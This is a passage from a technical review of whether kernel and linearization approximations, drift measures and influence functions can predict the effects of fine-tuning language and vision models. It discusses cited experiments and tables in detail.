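| TREC (question types) | 27.4 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 77% |
| QNLI (entailment) | 51.2 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 75% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 48.1 | 68.7 | 60.4 | 60% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 57% |

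The kernel matched or nearly matched fine-tuning on reviews, but on SNLI it scored 11.8 points lower and missed more than two fifths of fine-tuning's gain. The match on reviews was close partly because the model had little left to learn, since it already classified 79% of the SST-2 reviews correctly before fine-tuning.

Averaged over the 13 tasks other than TREC, the gap between the kernel and full fine-tuning grew with more data, from 2.3 points at 16 examples per class to 3.1 at 64 and 4.1 at 512. With 512 examples per class, the gap on TREC narrowed to 9.0 points, but the gap on MNLI widened from 8.3 to 11.0. Training on a larger dataset therefore weakened the match more than making many passes over a tiny one.

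For Adam, Malladi and colleagues used their kernel based on gradient signs, in which one step on x′ changes the output at x by

−η sign(χ) ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)).

This kernel is asymmetric, meaning that swapping x and x′ changes its value, but standard kernel regression assumes a symmetric kernel. With the special solver that the asymmetric kernel needs, accuracy on TREC was 21.0%, lower than before training, while Adam reached 92.6%. A symmetric variant, which takes the signs of both gradients, reached 82.0%. The underlying approximation of Adam was more accurate, since fine-tuning with gradient signs alone ended within 3.2 points of Adam on the six sentence-pair tasks with 64 examples per class. This approximation may not hold for longer runs, because Littwin and Yang (2023) found that no kernel can describe Adam training in general when batches are large.

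Malladi and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose how strongly to regularize the kernel and how much to rely on the model's original outputs, as well as the learning rate and batch size for fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore compare the best accuracy that each method can reach. They do not test whether the kernel predicts the model's outputs after a given number of steps at a given learning rate, which is what a developer who has already fixed both needs to know.

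### How strict was the test for kernel behaviour?

The headline result is that the kernel consistently solves 12 of the 14 tasks, and that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour on 8 of those 12. Malladi and colleagues used three criteria:

- The kernel solves a task if it reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- Linearization holds if the linearized model, given the weight changes from the finished run, recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
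- Features count as fixed if the entries of the kernel change by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their size.

They set these thresholds by hand, for ease of presentation, and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

The 90% rule is easy to pass when the starting model is already good. On CR, 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy is 84.9%, and the model scored 86.2% before any training, so a forecast of no change would have counted as solving the task. The number of solved tasks also depends on how the rule is applied. Malladi and colleagues judged each training set separately. Applying the rule to the average scores for plain gradient descent at 64 examples per class gives 11 solved tasks, because TREC, MNLI and SNLI fall short.

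A linearized model can satisfy the linearization rule despite large errors. On SST-5, the five-grade version of the film-review task, fine-tuning with Adam raised accuracy from 32.6% to 48.5%. The linearized model reached 42.9%, which easily satisfies the rule even though it misses about a third of the improvement.

The limit on kernel distance is looser still, because the features would count as fixed even if every entry of the kernel almost tripled. The measured distance for SST-2 was 0.66, far from the unchanging kernel that the theory assumes. The distance was also a poor guide to how well the kernel matched fine-tuning. It was similar for SNLI, at 0.75, but the kernel was 11.8 points less accurate than fine-tuning on SNLI and only 0.5 points less accurate on SST-2.

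### The prompt and the learning rate

The kernel matched fine-tuning much less well without the fill-in-the-blank prompt. Malladi and colleagues tested the usual alternative, which is to add a new output layer for the task. They trained this layer on its own before fine-tuning the whole model. With 64 examples per class, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 16.4 points on QQP, a task of detecting duplicate questions, compared with 2.8 points with the prompt.

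The prompt's wording also affected the kernel more than it affected fine-tuning. With 16 examples per class on SST-2, the kernel scored 88.3% with the prompt "It was ___." and 78.3% when the blank directly followed the review. Fine-tuning scored 89.0% and 88.1%, respectively. A kernel fixed at the starting weights could not adapt to the unnatural prompt as fine-tuning could.

This fits Malladi and colleagues' proof for very wide networks, which requires a suitable prompt and assumes that the model's initial error on the task vanishes as the model grows wider. They roughly checked this assumption by comparing the initial error of RoBERTa-base with that of RoBERTa-large, which is wider but also deeper. The larger model's error was lower on four of nine tasks, the same on two and higher on three, which is weak support for the assumption at best.

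Malladi and colleagues also suggest that poor prompts explain the failures. The TREC prompt adds little more than a colon, and the label "Maybe" produces ungrammatical sentences in MNLI and SNLI. This may be right, but the kernel did much better on RTE, which uses nearly the same template as MNLI. They describe fine-tuning on entailment tasks as a deeper mystery.

On AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, the asymmetric kernel nearly matched Adam's accuracy with 64 examples per class (86.2% versus 86.8%), but the Adam runs failed the linearization test on every training set. Malladi and colleagues think that a very small learning rate could solve this task within the lazy regime. The search for the best validation score instead selected a larger learning rate, which took the run out of that regime. Developers normally tune the learning rate for performance too, so they may often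 leave the lazy regime without noticing.

### Linearizing a finished run or training a linearized model

Researchers can compare a network with its linearized model in two ways. The first is to put the weight changes from an ordinary, finished run into the first-order expansion, which tests whether the run stayed where the expansion is accurate. The second is to train the linearized model itself, which tests whether the features at the starting weights are good enough for the task. Only the second can forecast the effects of fine-tuning, because the first needs the finished run.

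The answers differ in the earlier example with two weights. Ordinary training raised each weight by 1, and putting those changes into the expansion gives an output of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, short of the target of 4. The trained linearized model reaches the target exactly but overestimates the change in the probe by 50%.

Malladi and colleagues found a similar gap. On SNLI with 64 examples per class, Adam raised accuracy from 49.8% to 76.9%. Kernel regression reached 66.8%, but the first-order expansion using Adam's own weight changes reached only 56.9%. With 16 examples per class, the expansion scored 47.2%, lower than the model before fine-tuning. The starting features could support a fairly good classifier, but Adam's solution depended on changing them.

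Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, made both comparisons for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned image encoders of three sizes on eight tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs and satellite photographs. They mainly studied combining models by adding up the weight changes from separate runs. They give the separate models' accuracies only in plots, so the approximate values here are rough estimates from their numbers for combined models. For the smallest encoder, ViT-B/32, accuracy was 48% before training and about 93% after ordinary fine-tuning. Linearizing the finished runs gave about 70%, and training the linearized model gave about 90%.

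Linearizing the finished runs recovered about half of the improvement, which is at the threshold in Malladi and colleagues' test. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues treat the same shortfall as a clear sign that fine-tuning did not happen in the linear regime. Their reading seems better for forecasting, where an error of half the effect is large.

Training the linearized model loses much less accuracy, and recent results roughly agree on how much. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 90.9% for separately fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models. Their linearized counterparts are estimated to average about 88%. The gap is about 1 point for the larger encoder ViT-L/14, and about 3 points for the language model T5-base on six entailment tasks.

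In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network to imitate a linearized one while both learned the same task. The ordinary network was more accurate on every task, for both image and language models, which they attribute to the greater flexibility of ordinary training. However, the linearized model was also trained with a penalty on changes to its outputs for other data. This may have lowered its accuracy, so the gap may not be due to linearization alone.

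Training the linearized model is also a poor way to save compute. Sommariva and colleagues measured 497 milliseconds per training step for the linearized ViT-B/32 and 223 for the ordinary one. A developer who wants the result of a single run would do better to fine-tune the ordinary model.

### Reusing gradients across many datasets

First-order methods can save a lot of compute when a developer wants to compare many possible runs, because the same gradients serve for all of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, used this to choose which datasets to add when fine-tuning for a target task. Their method has four steps:

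1. Fine-tune the model once on all the candidate datasets together.
2. Record each example's output and gradient at the resulting weights, and compress each gradient to 100 numbers with a random projection.
3. For each subset of datasets, fit a logistic regression on the compressed gradients, which finds the further weight change that the linearized model would make.
4. Use that weight change to estimate the loss on the target task.

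The regression takes less than two seconds per subset. To check the estimates, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original pretrained model on many of the subsets. They report an error within 1%, but this is the squared relative error. Its square root gives a typical error of about 1.6% for Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, a set of instructions that they divided into 38 tasks. The largest was about 9%, for GPT-2 on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions. The method used 18 to 45 times less computation than fine-tuning on each subset.

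These results are good, and much better than those from simpler gradient comparisons. When Li and colleagues measured the cosine between the average gradients of two Alpaca tasks, it had a correlation below 0.2 with the loss after fine-tuning on both. But a small relative error does not guarantee a correct ranking. If the losses for all subsets lay within 2% of each other, always guessing their average would give about as small an error. The stronger evidence is that models trained on datasets chosen from the estimates came within about 1 point of models trained on datasets chosen by actual fine-tuning.

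The method works partly because it expands around weights that its first step has already trained on every candidate dataset, rather than around the starting weights. The expansion therefore has to cover only the remaining differences between subsets. In tests on 12 language models, the fine-tuned weights were on average within 0.25% of the expansion point, relative to the size of the weights. The error can still grow quickly over that distance. For TinyLlama-1.1B, the typical output error rose from about 2% at a distance of 0.20% to about 7% at 0.25%.

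The method therefore helps a developer decide which datasets to keep, but it cannot be used to predict the effects of training before any training is done. If the full mixture caused some harmful behaviour, the developer could observe it directly after the first step. Li and colleagues mention follow-up work in which many language models did not need this step when fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. Skipping it would bring the method closer to predicting effects before training.

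*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the kernel at the pretrained weights to estimate each training example's Shapley value, which is its average effect on test accuracy when it joins subsets of the other examples, from none of them to all of them. The Shapley value can capture effects that removing one example at a time misses. In the earlier case of two identical training examples, removing either one changes the probe by 0. Adding one to an empty dataset raises the probe by 2, and adding it when the other is already present raises the probe by 0. Each example therefore has a Shapley value of 1, and the two values add up to the full effect of 2.

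Computing these values exactly would require fine-tuning a model on every possible subset of the examples. A common shortcut is to add the examples one at a time in random orders, but with 1,000 examples and 100 orders this would still take 100,000 fine-tuning runs. Wang and colleagues replace each run with kernel regression. They compute the kernel once for all the examples and use the relevant part of it for each subset. They report that their method outperformed others at explaining predictions, choosing training data and finding wrong labels.

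Scores of this kind can be useful even if the kernel doesn't accurately predict each run. A mislabelled example can lower the accuracy of both the kernel and the fine-tuned model, even if their accuracies differ by ten points. Averaging over many subsets also cancels random errors, but not errors that all the subsets share, such as the kernel's omission of feature change. Wang and colleagues justify substituting the kernel for fine-tuning by citing the accuracy comparisons of Wei, Hu and Steinhardt and of Malladi and colleagues. They also leave the model's starting outputs out of their regression, so it estimates which label the model will choose, not how much its behaviour will change.

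### From task accuracy to behaviour on probes

If the kernel at the starting weights misses two fifths of the improvement on SNLI, a developer has little reason to trust its predictions about other behaviour after the same run. Equal accuracy shows that the starting features were sufficient for the task, but Malladi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may not have used them. They therefore treat equal accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for kernel behaviour.

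Two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers. On SST-2, the kernel misclassified 10.8% of the test reviews and the fine-tuned model misclassified 10.3%. If they never misclassified the same review, they would disagree on 21.1% of the reviews. Their actual disagreement is probably much lower, but the accuracies alone do not rule out a figure that high.

Accuracy is also insensitive to choices that can greatly affect predictions for a probe. In an earlier example with a linear model, the plain kernel's forecast of an Adam run underestimated the change in the probe by a factor of about nine. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments with 64 examples per class, the plain kernel and the symmetric sign kernel scored within 4.2 points of each other on all 14 tasks, and within 0.1 points on SST-2. A developer cannot tell from such close scores which kernel would better predict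 the size of an effect outside the task.

Kernel regression can match fine-tuning well on the task and poorly elsewhere, partly because both fit the same training labels, which tends to give them similar answers on similar test inputs. If the training data contain only code, no label constrains the answer to a probe about, say, harmful advice, so the forecast for that probe depends entirely on the kernel entries that link it to the training examples. This is how the linearized model in the two-weight example could fit its training target exactly and still get the probe wrong.

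Combining fine-tuned models gives some experimental evidence on behaviour outside the training task, because each model's weight change then also affects inputs from tasks it was not trained on. When Porrello and colleagues added up the weight changes from eight ordinary ViT-B/32 models, each trained on a different task, the average accuracy over the eight tasks was 32.0%, well below the pretrained model's 48.4%. The same sum for linearized models gave 76.7%, even though the two kinds of model differ by only about 3 points on their own tasks. The sum exaggerates the problem because it moves the weights much further than any single run does. When Porrello and colleagues scaled each sum to its best size, the accuracy was 73.5% for the ordinary models and 78.8% for the linearized ones.

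## How much do features move, and do one-step predictions survive many epochs?

We can't tell from similar accuracy whether fine-tuning changed a model's features, so some researchers measure the features before and after training. Their results seem to conflict, partly because their measures respond to different kinds of change.

### Three measures of drift

To compute kernel alignment, researchers treat the kernels before training, K₀, and at a later time, K_t, as long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them:

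cos(K₀, K_t) = ⟨K₀, K_t⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖K_t‖).

The kernel can change by a sizeable amount even when the cosine is close to 1. If we rescale K₀ to fit K_t as closely as possible, the remaining difference is √(1 − cos²) times the size of K_t, which is 14% at a cosine of 0.99.

Even a tiny change in the kernel can matter when the gradients of different examples have a lot in common. Suppose two inputs have the output gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) before training, and both have the gradient (10, 1) afterwards. The kernels before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.99995. Yet before training the model could learn to give the two inputs different outputs, whereas afterwards any small update changes both outputs equally.

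Language models may well have a large shared component of this kind. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* reports the effective rank of kernels computed at single token positions, which is the sum of a kernel's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The effective rank was between 1.5 and 5.2 in RoBERTa-base, SmolLM2-135M and LLaMA-3-8B, so a single direction accounted for 19% to 67% of the total.

Relative kernel distance also registers changes in size. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, compute it separately for each pair of inputs:

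|K_t(x, x′) − K₀(x, x′)| / |K₀(x, x′)|.

The weakness of this version is that an entry close to zero can show an enormous relative change that hardly affects training.

Principal angles compare the model's activations instead of its gradients. For each layer, Nguyen and colleagues find the k directions in which the activations are largest, before and after training, and average the angles between the two sets of directions. The average is 0 if both sets span the same subspace and π/2 if the subspaces are perpendicular. The angles don't measure how large the activations are in each direction, so the researchers also measure the change in the activations' singular values.

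Activations determine only part of the kernel. A weight matrix that receives the activations a has the output gradient δaᵀ, where δ describes how sensitive the output is to what the matrix computes. For a single token position, the matrix therefore contributes

(a · a′)(δ · δ′)

to the kernel entry for two inputs. Principal angles tell us about the first factor. The second can change even if the activations feeding into the matrix stay exactly as they were.

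### Why small weight changes do not guarantee a stable kernel

Comparing weights takes much less compute than comparing kernels, but a small change in the weights does not guarantee that the features are stable. When the weights move by Δθ, the gradient of an output changes by approximately H_f Δθ, where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of that output. The change in the kernel therefore depends on both how far the weights move and how sharply the output curves in that direction.

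In the earlier model with output ab, training moved both weights from 1 to 2 and quadrupled the kernel. If the model also had a million other weights of size 1 that did not affect this output, the same training would move the full weight vector by only 0.14% of its length, but the kernel would still quadruple.

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* justifies using the kernel at the starting weights on the grounds that mean weight drift in LLaMA-3-8B stayed below 0.011 in every parameter group. An average over so many weights could easily hide a change like the one above.

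Moving the weights the same distance can also affect one model more than another. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), longer pretraining makes a model's performance systematically more sensitive to changes in its weights. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. These results are about performance rather than kernels, but they mean that no single weight distance is safe for every model.

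Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values still helps. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) show that fine-tuning with an explicit penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights is equivalent to learning with the kernel. The gap between the real and the linearized model then depends on both the distance and the curvature, so a developer who checks only the distance can miss the effect of the curvature.

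### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Nguyen and colleagues find that supervised fine-tuning changes features much more than one kind of reinforcement learning does. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In the reinforcement learning they study, the model writes its own answers to problems, and an automatic checker rewards the correct ones.

Their kernel measurement uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 256 inputs and the gradients of the model's MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks between its attention layers. The relative distances clustered tightly around zero after reinforcement learning, but spread widely and lay much further from zero after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers show these results only as a histogram and did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In several pairs of models,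 the principal angles also showed more change after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well linearized models reproduce publicly released ones. They put the weight changes from each finished run into the first-order expansion and computed the KL divergence from the real model's next-token probabilities to the expansion's. The divergence is 0 if the two agree exactly.

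| Starting model | Trained model | Method | KL divergence | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.125 | 45.5% |
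| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.052 | 79.3% |

For both supervised fine-tuning runs, the first-order expansion did worse than a model that gave every token the same probability. These models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so such a uniform model would have a divergence of at most ln(150,000), or about 11.9. The expansion's divergence was higher than that in both runs.

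The table again shows that the amount of weight change is a poor guide to how well linearization works. Training left more of Klear-Reasoner's weights unchanged than DeepScaleR's or DeepCoder's, yet its linearized version was by far the worst of the six.

The low values for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. If a run hardly changes a model's outputs, any forecast of little or no change will have a low divergence. To show that the expansion captures what training did, the researchers would need to compare its error with the divergence between the trained model and the starting model, but they do not report that divergence. The evidence shows that these runs stayed where the linearized model is accurate, but not what share of the change in behaviour that model explains.

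The difference may also have causes other than the training method. The two runs from Qwen3-8B-Base make the fairest comparison because they share a starting model, but they differ in data and probably in length. Nguyen and colleagues used a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in their own reinforcement learning experiments, but they give no settings for the supervised run. A higher learning rate could account for some of the supervised run's drift.

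Reinforcement learning can also take a model out of the lazy regime if training runs long enough. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems that were hard for the model and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linearized approximation began to lose accuracy. The model gradually got worse at easier problems over the same period, so a developer using the approximation to forecast side effects would have had less accurate forecasts as this one developed.

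### Learning rate, epochs and LoRA

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* reports far more stable kernels under supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained four models on financial sentiment analysis and compared the kernels of 100 inputs before training with those after each of ten epochs. The table gives the cosine after the tenth epoch, with the unexplained remainder, √(1 − cos²), in brackets.

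| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.9991 (4%) | 0.9961 (9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9975 (7%) | 0.9853 (17%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.9989 (5%) | 0.9979 (6%) |
| Hermes3-8B | 0.9915 (13%) | 0.9883 (15%) |

Full fine-tuning rotated the kernel more than LoRA in all four models, though only slightly more in two of them. IA3, which trains even fewer parameters by learning to rescale activations, left the cosine at 0.9988 or higher. A developer who needs a first-order forecast to stay accurate has some reason to prefer LoRA or IA3, although the cosines don't measure how much more accurate the forecast would be.

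Most of the rotation happened early. With full fine-tuning, the cosine for Qwen3-8B fell to 0.9878 after one epoch and only to 0.9853 after nine more. In one LoRA run on Llama3-8B-Instruct, it fell to 0.9594 after the first epoch, a remainder of 28%, and then returned to 0.9993 after the second. Comparing only the first and last kernels would miss this temporary drop, even though the updates made during it still affect the final model.

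The amount and timing also depended on the task. When the researchers trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on legal questions, the remainder was still about 3% after ten epochs. On medical questions, it grew gradually from 4% after one epoch to 11% after ten. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* also reports that kernel movement in LLaMA-3-8B varied by task, and that most of it came early in training.

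Raising the learning rate tenfold made little difference. After 50 epochs on the financial task, the cosine was 0.9989 at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.9983 at 2 × 10⁻³. At a hundred times the original rate, training diverged. In the AG News runs in the previous section, by contrast, Malladi and colleagues suspected that a larger learning rate had taken training out of the lazy regime. LoRA on a large pretrained model may really be this stable, or a large shared component may dominate the cosine and hide the changes that matter.

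The way the researchers compute the kernel somewhat supports the second explanation. To save compute when selecting data, they take one gradient of the sum of the model's logits instead of a gradient for each logit. But raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the sum mostly tracks something that doesn't affect the model's answers. They report that this shortcut ranks kernel entries almost as the standard kernel does, with rank correlations above 0.95. Even so, if they also used it to measure drift, the cosines could overstate how stable the relevant part of the kernel was.

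These results may be consistent with those of Nguyen and colleagues. The kernel's overall size may have changed in both cases, which would affect relative distances but not the cosine. The runs may also have differed greatly in scale, since adapting a model to a narrow task with a small dataset is a much milder intervention than turning a base model into a reasoning model.

### Can relative influence stay stable when the kernel does not?

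Forecasts that only need to rank examples can make do with a weaker condition than a constant kernel. The kernel K is one of three factors in Ren and Sutherland's split of a one-step change. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Ren gives the other two explicitly, A for the probe's current probabilities and G for the training residual:

A(x′) = I − 1pᵀ and G(x, y) = p(x) − e_y.

Here p is the vector of the model's probabilities, 1 is a vector of ones, and e_y has a 1 at the correct answer y and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives one answer a probability of 90% and the other 10%, and a step raises the first answer's logit by 0.1, A turns this into a rise of 0.01 in the first log-probability and a fall of 0.09 in the second. The effect of a given kernel entry therefore depends on how confident the model already is.

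Ren used the digit experiment mentioned earlier to directly test his assumption that influences keep their ranking. He trained a small network for 1,000 epochs and, for each digit, tracked the size of the kernel block linking it to every other digit. Pairs that look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 8, kept strong links through most of training, while the link between 6 and 7 stayed weak.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Ren judges stability from plotted curves and gives no rank correlation. The size of a kernel block is also always positive, so a stable ranking of sizes does not show whether learning a 4 raises or lowers the probability of a particular answer for a 9. And a network trained from scratch on ten digits is very different from a pretrained language model, even if Ren likens its last 200 epochs to fine-tuning.

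*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with validating the assumption for language models as well. It then treats a stronger hypothesis as reasonable, namely that influences during fine-tuning resemble those during pretraining. A test within one fine-tuning run could not establish this stronger hypothesis.

Ren's experiments with language models also show why a stable kernel would not be enough to make one-step predictions hold over many epochs. He fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 questions with preferred answers, and tracked the log-probabilities of other responses to 500 of the questions. Rephrased versions of the preferred answers became more likely at first and less likely later in training, so a forecast from the first step would have gotten the later direction of change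 wrong.

Ren attributes the reversal to the residual. Learning an answer raises the probability of similar responses, but because probabilities must add up to 1, it also lowers the probability of all other responses. As the model learns the training answer, the upward effect on its rephrasings weakens until the downward effect is stronger. Ungrammatical responses have little in common with the training answer, and their probability fell throughout.

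A reversal like this can happen even when the kernel stays fixed. Suppose a linear model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. One training example has the output u and the other has the output 0.3v, both with a target of 1 under squared loss. The probe is u − v. At the start, u grows at a rate of 1 and v at a rate of 0.3, so the one-step prediction is that the probe will rise. But v must reach 3.33 to fit its example, while u only has to reach 1, so the probe ends training at −2.33.

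Ren observed something similar in a small network trained on artificial data with three classes. The network's predictions for mislabelled examples first moved towards the true class, because correctly labelled neighbours influenced them. Once the network had learned the neighbours, the neighbours' residuals became small, and the predictions for the mislabelled examples turned towards the wrong labels. Kernel regression can in principle predict this turn because it lets the residuals shrink, but one-step prediction cannot, however stable the features are.

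### How long does the first gradient point the right way?

The gradient of the training loss is the most relevant quantity to measure for one-step predictions. It combines the features with the residuals, so a change in either can rotate it. In the example with u and v, the cosine between the current gradient and the first one falls to 0.48 by time 3, although the kernel has not changed at all.

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (August 2025) measured this cosine in vision models. A task vector is the total change in the weights from fine-tuning. If each epoch is a single step of plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, the task vector after k epochs is

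θ_k − θ₀ = −η (∇L(θ₀) + ∇L(θ₁) + … + ∇L(θ_{k−1})).

After one epoch, it is exactly the first gradient multiplied by −η. In later epochs an error appears, because each gradient comes from slightly different weights, and the paper proves a bound on this error. A simple version of such a bound assumes that no gradient is longer than G and that the gradient changes by at most β for each unit that the weights move. The task vector then differs from −kη∇L(θ₀) by at most

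½ η² β G k(k − 1).

The possible error is zero for k = 1 and grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs, while the predicted change grows only in proportion to that number.

In the experiments, the gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine above 0.8 with the first. This is a strong similarity, since two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions have a cosine close to zero. When several gradients each have a cosine of at least 0.8 with the first, so does their sum, whatever their lengths. The first gradient is therefore a good guide to the direction of the task vector, the total change in the weights, after five epochs of plain gradient descent.

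The cosine is a less reliable guide to a particular probe. At a cosine of 0.8, a gradient can have a component perpendicular to the first one that is 60% of its length. If the probe depends only on that component, the one-step prediction is zero even though training changes the probe. This is how the harm arose in the earlier example with the weights q and p. The cosine also doesn't measure the length of the gradients, and a forecast that repeats the first step will overshoot if they get shorter.

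It is unclear how far this finding extends to language models. The equality after one epoch holds only for plain gradient descent with a single step per epoch. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam and small batches, so one epoch may contain hundreds of steps, and even the first step does not follow the gradient exactly.

### Does less drift mean a more accurate forecast?

Researchers measure drift before trusting a forecast mainly because they expect more drift to mean more error. Testing this would require measuring both on the same runs, which the studies above come close to doing. Nguyen and colleagues measured kernel distance on their own models but linearization error mainly on public ones, and only for finished runs. Malladi and colleagues recorded both kernel distance and accuracy, but the distance was a poor predictor of how well the kernel matched fine-tuning.

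*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* compares kernel regression with LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for Llama3-8B-Instruct, in three of the domains where it measured drift. The table gives average accuracies (%) and the kernel cosine after three epochs, the length of the fine-tuning runs.

| Domain | Before training | Fine-tuned | Kernel regression | Kernel cosine |
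|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 72.5 | 77.3 | 71.6 | 0.9991 |
| Legal | 58.9 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 0.9996 |
| Depression diagnosis | 78.8 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 0.9989 |

Kernel regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy in every domain, which the researchers take as further evidence that a fixed kernel describes fine-tuning well. But in the financial domain, predicting no change in accuracy would have been closer to the fine-tuned result than kernel regression was. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.8 points there, while kernel regression ended 0.9 points below the model before fine-tuning, even though the kernel had hardly rotated.

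Part of this gap may come from a slight difference in task. The fine-tuned model wrote out its reasoning before answering, whereas kernel regression chose directly between labels. The data also cover only three domains with almost identical cosines, so they cannot show whether errors grow with drift. They do suggest that a forecast can be inaccurate even when the cosine is above 0.99.

A better test would compute the forecast from the starting weights, compare it with the actual result on the probe at many checkpoints, and measure drift only in the kernel entries that link the probe to the training data. A cosine over the whole kernel mixes these entries with many that are irrelevant to the probe. In the model with the output ab, for example, the forecast for the end of training was wrong because the entry linking the probe to the training example grew more slowly than the training example's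 entry with itself.

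## Do influence functions predict what retraining does?

Influence functions start from the trained weights and estimate how the model would differ if certain examples had been missing. Researchers usually test them by leaving examples out:

1. Train a model and choose a test input.
2. Estimate how removing each training example would change the loss on that input.
3. Remove one example or a group, train again and record the actual change. Repeat this for other examples or groups.
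4. Compute the correlation between the estimated and actual changes.

To save compute, many researchers continue training from the trained weights in step 3 instead of starting again from scratch.

### Early successes

The formula works well when its assumptions hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 weights on 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The model's loss is convex, so it has a single minimum. They picked a test image the model got wrong and removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

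They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not fully converged after 500,000 steps, and its loss was not convex, so they added damping of 0.01. They removed the 100 most influential images one at a time, each time training for another 30,000 steps from the final weights. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, which encouraged researchers to use influence functions on much larger networks.

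Testing only the most influential examples makes a high correlation easier to reach, because some of them strongly raise the loss and others strongly lower it. Suppose half the effects are positive, the estimates get every sign right, and the estimated and actual sizes are both spread evenly between 1 and 2. The Pearson correlation would be 0.96 even if the estimated sizes were unrelated to the actual ones.

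### Larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi ran the test on many more networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They began with tiny networks for classifying iris flowers. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. An inaccurate inverse Hessian cannot explain these failures, because the networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly.

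The experiments on larger networks used two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and the 40 most influential training images for each. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
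|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each number comes from a single test image and 40 training images, so its standard error could be as large as 0.16. The small differences between neighbouring rows therefore mean little, but the drop on MNIST from above 0.8 to about 0.2 is too large to be due to chance. The effect of weight decay is less clear, since removing it lowered the small CNN's correlation on MNIST from 0.87 to 0.35 but raised ResNet18's on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69.

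For the small CNN, the correlation also varied across test images, from 0.38 to 0.92. It was much lower for training images of modest estimated influence than for the most influential ones, so the estimates were more useful for identifying the most important examples than for ranking the rest.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. But they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for that layer. With the other layers fixed, the loss is convex in the last layer's weights, which makes the test easier and could hide an effect of depth. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that the correlation fell sharply as networks grew.

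Epifano and colleagues blame the tests more than the influence functions. They show two cases with the same Spearman correlation of 0.85, but the estimates followed the actual changes closely in one and deviated widely in the other. They also found that the test loss of an MNIST model fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. These findings are good reasons to distrust the tests' high scores as much as their low ones.

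### Noise between training runs
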